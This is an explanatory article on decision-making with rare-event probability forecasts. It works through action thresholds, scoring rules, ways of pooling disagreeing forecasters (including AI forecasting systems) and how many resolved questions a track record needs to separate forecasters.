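# Choosing between one strong forecaster and a disagreeing ensemble for rare catastrophic events

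## The decision and the basic concepts

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that an event will happen. When the event is a rare disaster, such as a pandemic, a reactor accident or a catastrophic failure of an AI system, competent forecasters' probabilities can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. Whether to pay for a precaution may then depend on which forecaster the decision-maker believes.

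Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability of the same disaster over the same period. Forecaster A has the best track record, meaning the best scores on questions whose outcomes are now known, and puts the probability at 0.1%. Forecaster B puts it at 2% and forecaster C at 10%. A fully effective precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million, so it is worth buying if the probability exceeds 0.5%. Someone who trusts B or C would therefore buy it, but someone who trusts A would not. But A earned that track record on ordinary questions, such as those about elections and prices, and none of them resembled this disaster.

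### The action threshold

The 0.5% comes from the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century and which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains for users of weather forecasts. Taking the precaution costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Without the precaution, there is no loss if the event doesn't happen and the full loss, *L*, if it does, so at probability *q* the average loss is *q* × *L*. The precaution is cheaper when *C* is smaller than *q* × *L*, or equivalently when *q* is larger than *C*/*L*. This ratio is the action threshold, and here it is 1/200, or 0.5%.

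| Forecaster | Probability | Average loss without the precaution | Cost of the precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 | do nothing |
| B | 2% | 4 | 1 | take it |
| C | 10% | 20 | 1 | take it |

For a yes-or-no choice, a forecast matters only through the side of the threshold on which it falls. B and C differ by a factor of five and recommend the same action. A could quadruple the estimate to 0.4% without changing anything, while a further step to 0.6% would reverse the advice. The threshold also settles whether the quarrel among the three is worth having. If the precaution cost 30, the threshold would be 15% and all three would advise against it; if it cost 0.1, the threshold would be 0.05% and all three would advise for it. Only a threshold between 0.1% and 10% makes the choice of source decisive. (A precaution that comes in many sizes is different, since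 the best size can shift with every change in the probability.)

Thresholds in everyday use are mostly higher than 0.5%. Richardson lists cost-to-loss ratios from earlier work: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The ratio is lower for catastrophes because the loss is so large relative to the cost. The decision then depends on probabilities of a fraction of a percent, which few people have much practice judging.

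The model also assumes that every consequence has a numerical value and that the decision maker cares only about the average expense over many occasions. These assumptions are harder to justify for a catastrophe. A road authority can think in averages because it meets icy nights every winter. A government that faces one possible catastrophe has no long run over which to average, and may reasonably treat a loss of 200 as worse than two hundred losses of 1. If it counts the loss as 500, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and if it counts the loss as more than 1,000, the precaution is justified even at A's forecast. An imperfect precaution raises the threshold. If it costs 1 and prevents only half of the original loss of 200, the threshold is 1%. The rule also treats the stated probability as accurate, which is safe only if past forecasts of that size have matched how often the events happened.

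### Base rates and calibration

Many experts avoid using numbers. At a June 2026 panel, forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock said that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Such phrases are too vague to compare with a threshold or to score afterwards.

A forecast usually starts from the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event occurred. If a disaster struck in 2 of 1,000 comparable years, the base rate is 0.2% a year, or about 2% over ten years, so two forecasts can be compared only if they cover the same period. Forecasters can also disagree in good faith about which past years are comparable. Suppose one of the two disasters fell within the 100 years that most resemble the present. A forecaster who counts only those years gets 1% a year, which is five times the first figure and above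 a 0.5% threshold rather than below it, even though neither forecaster made an arithmetic error.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 10% probability on fifty occasions is well calibrated at that level if the event happens on about five of them. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports an early check of this kind on 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell in only half of the cases to which the forecasters had given 80% or more. A user who knows this can read "80% or more" as "about half", and Richardson recommends making such a correction before applying the threshold rule. The correction requires a stock of past forecasts at the same probability level.

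A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who announces the base rate every day is perfectly calibrated in the long run but never distinguishes a dangerous day from a safe one. Tetlock describes a second property, resolution, which is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that do not.

### The Brier score and the log score

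Two formulas reward both properties in a single number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 30% for an event that happens scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49; if it does not happen, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. Brier worked through ten forecasts during a spell in which rain fell three times. A forecaster with no ability to tell the days apart does best by stating 30% every time, which gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10. (Brier's own figures are twice these, because his formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain and so runs from 0 to 2.)

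The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and values nearer zero are better. Some papers, including Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), put a minus sign in front so that lower is better. With natural logarithms, the three forecasts of the disaster would score as follows.

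| Forecaster | Brier, no disaster | Brier, disaster | Log, no disaster | Log, disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1%) | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| B (2%) | 0.0004 | 0.960 | −0.020 | −3.91 |
| C (10%) | 0.01 | 0.810 | −0.105 | −2.30 |

If the disaster happens, A's penalty is somewhat larger than C's under the Brier score and three times as large under the log score. A forecaster who had said 0% would get 1, the worst possible Brier score, and a log score of minus infinity.

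Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability he or she believes. For someone who believes 2%, stating 2% gives an expected Brier score of 0.02 × 0.9604 + 0.98 × 0.0004, or 0.0196. Stating 0% gives 0.0200, and stating 10% gives 0.0260. The honest forecast is therefore the best of the three, but it is only 0.0004 better than stating 0%.

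A forecaster's score is a poor measure of skill on its own, because it also depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record is unimpressive. Fair tests therefore give every forecaster the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run one tournament for AI systems and another for professional human forecasters. A third of the AI systems' questions were also in the professionals' tournament, and the AI systems could not see the professionals' answers.

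Even when forecasters answer the same questions, which one ranks best can depend on the scoring formula. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. This matters in practice because forecasting platforms use different scores: Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. In an invented example, 2 of 100 questions about possible disasters resolve as yes. One forecaster gave 0.1% every time and another gave 6% every time. The first does better on the Brier score (0.0200 against 0.0212), and the second does better on the log score (−0.117 against −0.139). If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 200, a client of the first forecaster never acts and loses 400, while a client of the second acts every time and pays 100.

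The Brier score can mislead here, for a reason Richardson gives. Measured against the base-rate forecast, it equals the total benefit to a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Only one in two hundred of those users has a threshold below 0.5%, so a ranking by Brier score mostly reflects the needs of people who face quite different decisions. Anyone told that A has the best record should therefore ask which score produced the ranking.

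### Who the forecasters are

A superforecaster is someone researchers selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to Harvard Kennedy School, their accuracy comes less from inside knowledge than from habits of mind: thinking in probabilities, revising them as evidence arrives and committing to specific numbers. Researchers now use superforecasters as the human benchmark for machines.

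An AI forecaster is a system built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that researches a question and states a probability. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author is a forecaster and works with a company that builds such systems, describes one that read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The author estimates that such a system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Like people, it sometimes misapplies probability, relies too heavily on its own reasoning or misses a connection.

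"AI forecasts" can mean forecasts made by AI systems or forecasts about AI, such as when machines will match human experts or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasts by AI systems now produce sharp conflicts because anyone can easily ask several systems about a rare disaster, and their records on short-term questions are not enough to determine which answer to believe. Forecasts about AI produce sharp conflicts because no earlier catastrophe of this kind provides a base rate, so each estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's theory of how the technology will develop. The two kinds overlap when someone asks an AI system to forecast the future of AI.

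### Follow, merge or keep apart

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same event from different people or models, whether or not anyone merges them into one number. A decision maker who has forecasts from A, B and C can do three things with them.

One option is to follow the best source, which means acting on A's 0.1% and not taking the precaution. Some forecasters really are more skilled than others, and mixing a good forecast with worse ones may make it less accurate. But this option depends on A's skill carrying over from ordinary questions to this one. If it doesn't and C is right, doing nothing costs 19 more on average than taking the precaution, whereas taking the precaution when A is right wastes 0.8.

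Another option is to merge the forecasts with a pooling rule, a formula that turns several probabilities into one. The plain average of the three is about 4%, well above the threshold, though other formulas and weights give different numbers. Merging uses every forecaster's information and produces a number that can be compared directly with the threshold, but it loses the disagreement. Three forecasters who all said 4% would produce the same average, yet the decision maker would be in a very different position. Telling the Future makes a related complaint about single probabilities from any source, which is that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so.

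The remaining option is to keep the forecasts separate and look for an action that works reasonably well under several of them. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued for something close to this in climate policy. He thought that difficulty in combining expert judgments was a warning that the analysis had the wrong form. In his view, a single combined estimate would suit an imaginary world ruler with one cost-benefit calculation to perform, but real audiences are seldom like that. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river rehabilitation, adds that wide differences between judgments may reflect separate schools of thought, and that it can then be better to trace what each judgment implies for the decision than to average them.

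Keeping the forecasts separate can also prompt the decision maker to look for more options. Suppose a partial measure costs 0.1 and prevents 120 of the 200 in losses. It is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.083%. Even A's estimate is higher than that, so by all three forecasts the measure is better than doing nothing, although by B's and C's the full precaution is better still. When no such measure exists, the decision maker needs a further rule for acting on several probabilities at once, and some of these rules give the most alarming forecast great influence. Someone must then decide which forecasts to include, since adding a fourth forecast of 40% could change the decision.

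## How forecasts are combined, and what the mathematics guarantees

A short theorem guarantees that the plain average of the three disaster forecasts (0.1%, 2% and 10%) will score at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. It doesn't guarantee that the average will beat the best forecaster, so it doesn't settle whether to use A or the whole group.

### The ambiguity decomposition

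Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), derived the theorem for neural networks, which are programs that learn a numerical relationship from examples. They pointed out that it holds for any other kind of predictor. Let *p* be one forecaster's probability, *m* the average of all the probabilities and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. The forecaster's error, *p* − *y*, is the sum of *p* − *m* and *m* − *y*. Squaring that sum gives (*p* − *m*)² plus (*m* − *y*)² plus twice the product of the two parts. When we average over all the forecasters, the product term disappears, because the forecasts above *m* exceed it by exactly as much in total as the others fall short of it. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

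(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*p* − *y*)² − average of (*p* − *m*)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread. The equation also holds for a weighted average if the weights add up to 1 and are the same in every term. The calculation for forecasters A, B and C is as follows.

| Outcome | Mean Brier score of A, B and C | Spread | Brier score of the average | Best member |
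|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.00347 | 0.00184 | 0.00163 | A, 0.000001 |
| Disaster | 0.92280 | 0.00184 | 0.92096 | C, 0.81 |

The spread cannot be negative, so the average forecast's score is never worse than the members' average score. But in both rows one member easily beats the average forecast. On a single yes-or-no question, some member must beat it whenever forecasters disagree, because it lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, and one of those is nearer to the outcome.

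The average can beat every member only over several questions, and only if different members are more accurate on different questions. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them 90% and 50%, and another gave them 50% and 90%. Each has a Brier score of 0.13, while their average, 70% both times, scores 0.09. If the first forecaster had said 90% both times, their score would have been 0.01, and averaging with the second would have raised it to 0.05. In general, the average beats the best member when the spread is larger than the gap between the members' mean score and the best member's score.

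The spread is also useful because anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known. The left side of the equation cannot be negative, so the members' mean squared error must be at least as large as their spread. Wide disagreement therefore proves that the forecasters are, on average, far from the outcome. As Krogh and Vedelsby warned, agreement doesn't prove that they are close to it, because three forecasters who overlook the same cause of disaster will agree and all be wrong. The lower limit on error is also weak when the probabilities are small. On the Brier scale, the gap between 0.1% and 10% is about as large as the gap between 50% and 60%, so a hundredfold disagreement about a disaster adds little to the spread.

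Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but their attempt to produce disagreement had mixed results. They trained five networks on the same 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each, in the hope that the extra diversity would outweigh the poorer training. The networks' average prediction was no more accurate than when every network had all 200. In other versions of the experiment, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Adding a dissenter to a panel carries the same risk, since the dissenter has to be reasonably accurate as well as different.

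### What correlated errors do to the gain

The decomposition describes what happened on questions that have already resolved. To predict how much averaging will help, one needs to know how the forecasters' errors move together. Bates and Granger supplied the formula in 1969, in a paper that, according to Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, many people regard as the founding work on the subject. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), state it for two forecasters whose errors have variances *s*₁² and *s*₂² and correlation *r*. If the first receives weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined forecast's error is

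*w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r* *s*₁*s*₂

The formula assumes that both forecasters are unbiased, meaning that each one's errors average to zero. The table below shows two cases. In the first, both forecasters have an error variance of 1. In the second, the better forecaster has a variance of 1 and the worse one a variance of 4.

| Correlation of errors | Equal skill, equal weights | Unequal skill, equal weights | Unequal skill, best weights | Best weight on the better forecaster |
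|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.05 | 0.80 | 1.33 |

Averaging two equally skilled forecasters halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only a tenth if the correlation is 0.8. With *n* equally skilled forecasters, the variance of the average is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single forecaster, where *r* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten forecasters reduces the variance to 0.82 of a single forecaster's, and averaging a thousand reduces it to just over 0.80.

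When skill is unequal, equal weights make the combination worse than the better forecaster alone in every row. The best weights can improve on the better forecaster, but at a correlation of 0.5 they give the worse forecaster no weight. At 0.8 the worse forecaster's weight is −0.33, which in effect uses that forecaster to estimate the error both share and subtracts part of it. Claeskens and colleagues show that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 in this example. A negative weight works only if the analyst knows the correlation accurately.

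High correlations between forecasters' errors seem to be normal. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, studied professional forecasters' predictions of American economic growth from 1968 to 2019. For every pair of forecasters with at least 40 quarters in common, they tried to remove the error caused by unforeseeable shocks. The remaining errors were positively correlated in every pair, and strongly so in most. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading language models also make highly correlated predictions.

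An error that all the forecasters make in the same direction is worse still. If A, B and C all learned from the same historical records, which omit a new way for the disaster to happen, averaging their forecasts does not correct the omission. The assumption of no bias is also hard to check for a rare event, because bias is the average error over many occasions and there have been few.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

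Economists have found many times that a simple average of forecasts does better than an average with weights calculated from past performance, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. It is puzzling because the Bates-Granger formula gives the weights that would minimise the error, and equal weights seem to ignore useful information if A has been more accurate than C.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, traced the puzzle to error in the weights. The formula requires the true variances and correlation, but an analyst has only estimates from a limited record. A different sample would have produced different estimates and so different weights. Equal weights are usually not ideal, but they require no estimation and so add no noise.

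Claeskens and colleagues showed that noise in an estimated weight adds to the variance of the combined forecast. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, the added variance is the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so it is largest when the forecasters tend to disagree most. An error of 0.1 in the weight moves the combined forecast by only 0.01 percentage points if the two forecasts are 2.0% and 2.1%, but by about one percentage point, twice the 0.5% threshold, if they are 0.1% and 10%.

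They also ran a simulation a million times with two simple forecasts and only 30 past observations from which to estimate the weight. When the two forecasts were about equally good, the full formula with estimated weights gave an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did. When one forecast was much better, estimated weights reduced the variance by up to about 15%. So equal weights tend to do better, which is the puzzle, but there are clear exceptions. Their advantage can also be very small. Smith and Wallis concluded, in a passage that Claeskens and colleagues quote, that it had no practical significance in one economic example. They advise anyone who does estimate weights to use each forecaster's own past errors and ignore the correlations between forecasters' errors, which are harder to estimate well.

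Elliott and Liao give a way to judge whether estimating weights is worthwhile. Under favourable conditions, estimating weights for *m* forecasters from *T* resolved cases makes the squared error roughly (*m* − 1)/*T* larger, proportionally, than it would be with the ideal weights. With 40 cases, the increase is 5% for three forecasters and over 22% for ten. Estimation is worthwhile only if the ideal weights would reduce the error by more than that compared with a simple average. In their data the potential reduction was often small, because the forecasters had similar skill and made similar errors. Among 6,648 groups of three forecasters, the simple average did better than the estimated weights about half the time on data not used to estimate them. They also show that when the ideal weights would reduce the error substantially and the forecasters' errors are positively correlated, the best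 policy is to drop some forecasters and average the rest equally.

Weights fitted to a short record of past forecasts can be unreliable. In *Designing Multi-model Applications with Surrogate Forecast Systems* (2020), Smith, Du and Higgins used a simple equation for a fluctuating animal population, so that they could generate as many outcomes as they liked, and built four imperfect models of it. They then fitted weights for a linear pool of the four models separately to each of 512 archives of 2,048 past forecasts and 512 archives of only 40, which is about as many as seasonal weather forecasters have. The weights hardly varied among the large archives but varied widely among the small ones, where models that contained useful information often received a weight of zero.

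Chance caused some of this. In a short record, a generally poor model may happen to come close to one outcome that the others missed. A short record may also contain none of a model's bad misses. Smith and colleagues found that this could happen with short-range forecasts, where the models did well, and that the fitting procedure then gave the model too much weight relative to the long-run average. A's record could have the same defect if it contains no disasters.

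Even so, the combined forecast usually beat the single model that looked best, and its advantage was greater when the short archive made the best model hard to identify. It did not always beat the best model when the researchers had tuned that model on a large archive. *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (Higgins, Du and Smith, 2018), an earlier version of the study, used a different fourth model and found the same pattern. The population equation is far simpler than the weather or a pandemic, and the researchers say the study shows a problem to test for in larger systems but does not measure how serious it is there.

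This research is a reason to be cautious about fitted weights, but it does not show that equal weights are right when one forecaster is much better than the rest.

### Four pooling rules and one set of forecasts

Combining forecasts requires choosing a formula as well as weights. Everything so far has concerned the linear pool, which is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability. The median is the middle forecast. Extremizing moves the combined forecast further from 50% after pooling.

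With equal weights, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. A probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204, and probabilities of 0.1% and 10% correspond to odds of 0.0010 and 0.1111. The cube root of the product of all three odds is 0.0131, and dividing this by 1.0131 gives a probability of 1.30%. Extremizing multiplies the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a chosen factor, which is the same as raising the odds to that power. A factor of 1.5 turns odds of 0.0131 into 0.0015, or a probability of 0.15%.

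| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Average loss without the precaution | Cheaper choice at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.03% | 8.1 | take it |
| Median | 2% | 4 | take it |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.30% | 2.6 | take it |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by 1.5 | 0.15% | 0.3 | do nothing |

Every row uses the same forecasts, weights and threshold, so only the pooling rule changes the decision. At a threshold of 1.5%, the precaution would also be unjustified under the logarithmic pool, but still justified under the median and the linear pool.

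Each of these rules is correct under a particular assumption about what the forecasters know and why they disagree, but no theorem shows that any one of them is correct in general.

### The linear pool

Suppose that A, B and C have different theories of how the disaster could happen, that one theory is true, and that the decision maker considers each equally likely. The probability of disaster is then the average of their forecasts of 0.1%, 2% and 10%. The linear pool is the only rule that gives this answer. It also makes the expected loss without the precaution equal to the average of the losses that the three forecasts imply (0.2, 4 and 20). Someone who accepts the equal weights and wants to minimise the average loss has no reason to use another rule.

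When the probabilities are small, the linear pool stays close to the highest forecast multiplied by its weight. C contributes 83% of the total here. Lowering A's forecast from 0.1% to zero would reduce the pool from 4.03% to 4.00%, while raising C's from 10% to 30% would increase it to 10.7%. With three equal weights and C at 10%, the pool cannot fall below 3.3%, whatever the other two forecasts are.

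Whether this is a fault depends on C. If C knows of a danger the others have missed, the linear pool preserves the warning. But if C is careless, or exaggerates to get attention, one person can trigger an expensive precaution for everyone. The only protection the rule allows is giving C a smaller weight, and the pooled forecast then depends mostly on how that weight is chosen.

The linear pool is also too cautious when calibrated forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, because averaging their forecasts does not add up the evidence behind them. Extremizing is meant to correct this.

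### The logarithmic pool

Suppose that A, B and C have seen the same evidence and share the same theory, and differ only because each judges the strength of the evidence with some random error. If each error is as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it, averaging the log-odds tends to cancel the errors, so the logarithmic pool is the right rule. This assumption seems natural for small probabilities, which people tend to misjudge by a factor of five or ten rather than by a fixed number of percentage points.

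Defenders of the geometric mean of odds also cite how it responds to new evidence. Suppose all three forecasters learn something that is twice as likely if a disaster is coming as if it is not, so each doubles their odds. The logarithmic pool gives 2.6% whether the forecasters update before pooling or someone updates the pooled figure afterwards. The linear pool gives 7.4% if they update first and 7.8% if they pool first, and this dependence on order looks like a mistake. Supporters of the linear pool can reply that the weights should change too. The evidence was more likely on C's theory than on A's, so C's weight should rise slightly, and with that change, both orders give 7.8%.

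A second defence of the logarithmic pool is that it has a guarantee under the log score much like the linear pool's under the Brier score. It beats the members' mean log score by an amount that depends only on how far the members disagree, not on whether the event happens. For A, B and C this amount is 0.029. The linear pool also never does worse than the members' mean log score, but its gain is 1.16 if the disaster happens and only 0.001 if it doesn't. On average, the linear pool scores better if the true probability is above about 2.4% and the logarithmic pool scores better if it is below, so one would need to know the probability being estimated to know which pool will do better.

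The guarantee does not hold for the Brier score. If the disaster happens, the logarithmic pool has a Brier score of 0.974, which is worse than the members' mean score of 0.923. Whether pooling always beats the average forecaster therefore depends on the pooling rule and the scoring rule.

The main objection to the logarithmic pool is that a single forecast near zero can dominate it. If A lowered the forecast from 0.1% to 0.001%, the pool would fall from 1.30% to 0.28% and the advice would change, although B and C still said 2% and 10%. If A said 0%, the pool would be zero whatever the others said. The difference between 0.1% and 0.001% may reflect only how confidently A likes to speak, and hardly any forecasting record is long enough to test this. Some analysts set a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%, before pooling, but the choice of minimum then becomes an important assumption.

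With the logarithmic pool, the total probability can also depend on how analysts divide a disaster into causes. Suppose the disaster could happen through an accident or through sabotage, but not both. One forecaster gives the accident 9% and the sabotage 1%, and another gives them 1% and 9%, so both put the total at 10%. Logarithmic pooling of each cause separately gives 3.1% for each and 6.1% in total (summed before rounding), which neither forecaster believes. The linear pool gives 5% for each and 10% in total. Analysts often divide catastrophes into causes, and with the logarithmic pool their choice of division can lower the estimate.

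### The median

The median suits a group in which most members are near the right answer and a few may be far off. If C said 90%, or A said zero, the median would still be 2%, so a typing error or deliberate exaggeration by one person does no harm.

That protection also excludes a minority whose forecasts are extreme because they know more. If 60 of 100 forecasters have never heard of a new hazard and the other 40 have studied it, the median will come from someone who hasn't heard of it. The median also depends on who is included. If two more forecasters who use A's method join and also say 0.1%, the median falls from 2% to 0.1% and the decision reverses, although the group has no new information. These duplicates affect the other rules too (the linear pool would fall to 2.5%), but only the median can jump from one group's forecast to the other's.

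With these three forecasters, the median is B's forecast. It lacks the linear pool's guarantee that its Brier score will be no worse than the members' average. If the disaster happens, the median scores 0.960, which is worse than the three members' average of 0.923.

### Extremizing and the base rate

To see the argument for extremizing, suppose an ordinary event has a base rate of 50%, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Their average is 70% by any of the rules above. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 2.33 by 2.33, and get a probability of 84%. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 2 gives the same answer. If both forecasters had read the same report, 70% would be right, and the factor should be 1. Using a factor of 1.5 therefore means guessing that the forecasters share some, but not all, of their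 information.

For a rare event, this reasoning can push the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and two forecasters each find independent evidence that is ten times as likely if a disaster is coming as if one is not. Each raises their estimate from 1% to 9.2%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say 50%. Extremizing by a factor of 2, which was exactly right in the previous example, turns 9.2% into 1.0%, which is the base rate before either forecaster found any evidence.

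The formula fails here because it moves probabilities away from 50%, while the evidence moved them away from 1%. It lowers any pooled forecast that is below 50%, as nearly every forecast of a rare catastrophe is. The reduction is proportionally larger for smaller probabilities. A factor of 1.5 reduces 10% to 3.6%, 1% to 0.10% and 0.1% to 0.003%.

Measuring the log-odds from the base rate corrects the formula. The adjustment then raises pooled forecasts that are above the base rate and lowers those that are below it. The next table applies this adjustment, with a factor of 1.5, to the logarithmic pool of A, B and C.

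| Starting point | Adjusted probability | Cheaper choice at a 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ordinary extremizing) | 0.15% | do nothing |
| Base rate of 5% | 0.65% | take the precaution |
| Base rate of 1% | 1.5% | take the precaution |
| Base rate of 0.1% | 4.5% | take the precaution |

A lower base rate produces a higher combined probability, because the same forecasts then imply stronger evidence of danger. If the forecasters all began at 0.1%, A found nothing that changed the estimate, while B and C found strong evidence of danger. If they all began at 5%, A and B found reassuring evidence and only C found a warning. The three final probabilities are the same in both cases, so the decision maker has to ask each forecaster which base rate they used and what evidence moved their estimate away from it.

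Another argument for lowering small probabilities doesn't depend on shared information. Probabilities can't be below zero, so careless estimates of a true probability of 0.1% will mostly be too high, and the linear pool preserves this excess. Such errors justify moving the forecast some way towards zero, but not necessarily as far as a factor of 1.5 moves it. For A, B and C, any factor above about 1.22 takes the logarithmic pool below the threshold. Analysts who choose the factor that would have scored best on past questions are relying on the same ordinary questions that produced A's record.

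## What a track record can show about rare events

How much weight A deserves depends partly on A's record. Suppose A and B had both forecast a long series of possible disasters like this one, with A giving each a 0.1% chance and B giving each a 2% chance. Showing which of them is right would take more outcomes than most records contain.

### Why the Brier score hardly registers the difference

If an event has true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². No forecaster can avoid the first term, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. If B is right, A's penalty is (0.001 − 0.02)², or about 0.00036 per question.

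A choice as minor as how to combine the same people's answers can change a Brier score by much more than A's penalty. On one public set of questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.1110 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.1123 for the mean, a gap more than three times A's penalty. If only one question in twenty concerned a rare disaster, A's penalty averaged over the whole set would be about 0.00002.

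*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how an average score can distort a ranking, using an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others, and scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another knows only the base rate for the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, and scores about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, although a client worried about disasters should hire the first.

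The worse forecaster can also score better by chance. Suppose again that B is right, and that A and B answer 100 questions of this kind. A gets the better Brier score if at most one disaster happens, which is 40% of the time. The log score makes this reversal less likely, because A gets the better log score only if no disaster happens, which is 13% of the time. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the scores differ because the Brier penalty for a given error is the same at every true probability, while the log penalty grows steeply near 0 and 100%.

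### How many questions would separate the forecasters

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the outcomes favour one forecaster over another. It is the probability that B gave to everything that happened, divided by the probability that A gave to it. A ratio of 20 would move someone who began undecided to about 95% confidence in B.

Each disaster multiplies the ratio by 20, because 2% is twenty times 0.1%. Each question without a disaster divides it by 0.999/0.98, or 1.019. In natural logarithms, each disaster adds 2.996 in B's favour, and each question without one adds 0.0192 in A's favour. The running total is the difference between the two forecasters' log scores.

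If B is right, the evidence moves towards B by an average of 0.02 × 2.996 − 0.98 × 0.0192 = 0.0411 per question. A ratio of 20 requires a total of 2.996, which takes about 2.996/0.0411 = 73 questions. If A is right, the evidence moves towards A by an average of 0.999 × 0.0192 − 0.001 × 2.996 = 0.0162 per question, so a ratio of 20 in A's favour takes about 185 questions. The next table gives the result for each pair.

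| Pair | Questions needed if the lower forecast is right | Questions needed if the higher forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.1%) and B (2%) | 185 | 73 |
| B (2%) and C (10%) | 58 | 36 |
| A (0.1%) and C (10%) | 30 | 8 |

Extreme disagreements are therefore the easiest to settle, provided that enough questions exist. The number needed grows quickly as the event becomes rarer. Distinguishing a forecast of 0.01% from one of 0.2%, the same factor of twenty, would take about 730 questions if the higher forecast were right.

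The figures are also averages, and a real series of 73 questions could differ from them. If B is right, there is a 23% chance of no disasters (0.98 to the power of 73), and the evidence would then favour A by about 4 to 1. There is a 34% chance of exactly one disaster, which would favour B by 5 to 1. The ratio passes 20 only if there are two or more disasters, which has a 43% chance, and it is then at least 100. If A is right, the evidence builds up slowly. It takes 157 questions in a row without a disaster to reach 20 to 1 in A's favour, and one disaster cancels nearly all of that evidence.

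Less evidence than this can change a decision. Suppose the decision maker leaves out C, starts with equal confidence in A and B, and acts on the weighted average of their forecasts. The average starts at 1.05%, above the 0.5% threshold for buying the precaution. After 69 questions without a disaster, confidence in A has risen enough to pull the average below the threshold, and the decision maker stops buying the precaution. If B is right, the chance of 69 questions passing without a disaster, and so of this happening, is one in four.

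Mistakes in recording outcomes also matter more when events are rare. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% in a set of questions that an automated search tool had resolved. Suppose A is right but the tool records 1% of non-events as events. The recorded rate would then be about 1.1%, and B would have the better expected score under both formulas.

### Comparable and independent questions

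The 73 questions must share whatever feature of the disaster causes A or B to misjudge it. A might estimate earthquake probabilities well, because past earthquakes are well catalogued, and still give probabilities that are far too low for accidents with a new technology. Adding 70 earthquake questions to the record would then provide little evidence about A's accuracy on the accident. Pooling questions about different hazards can show whether A's small probabilities are generally too small, but this helps only if A makes the same mistake about all of them.

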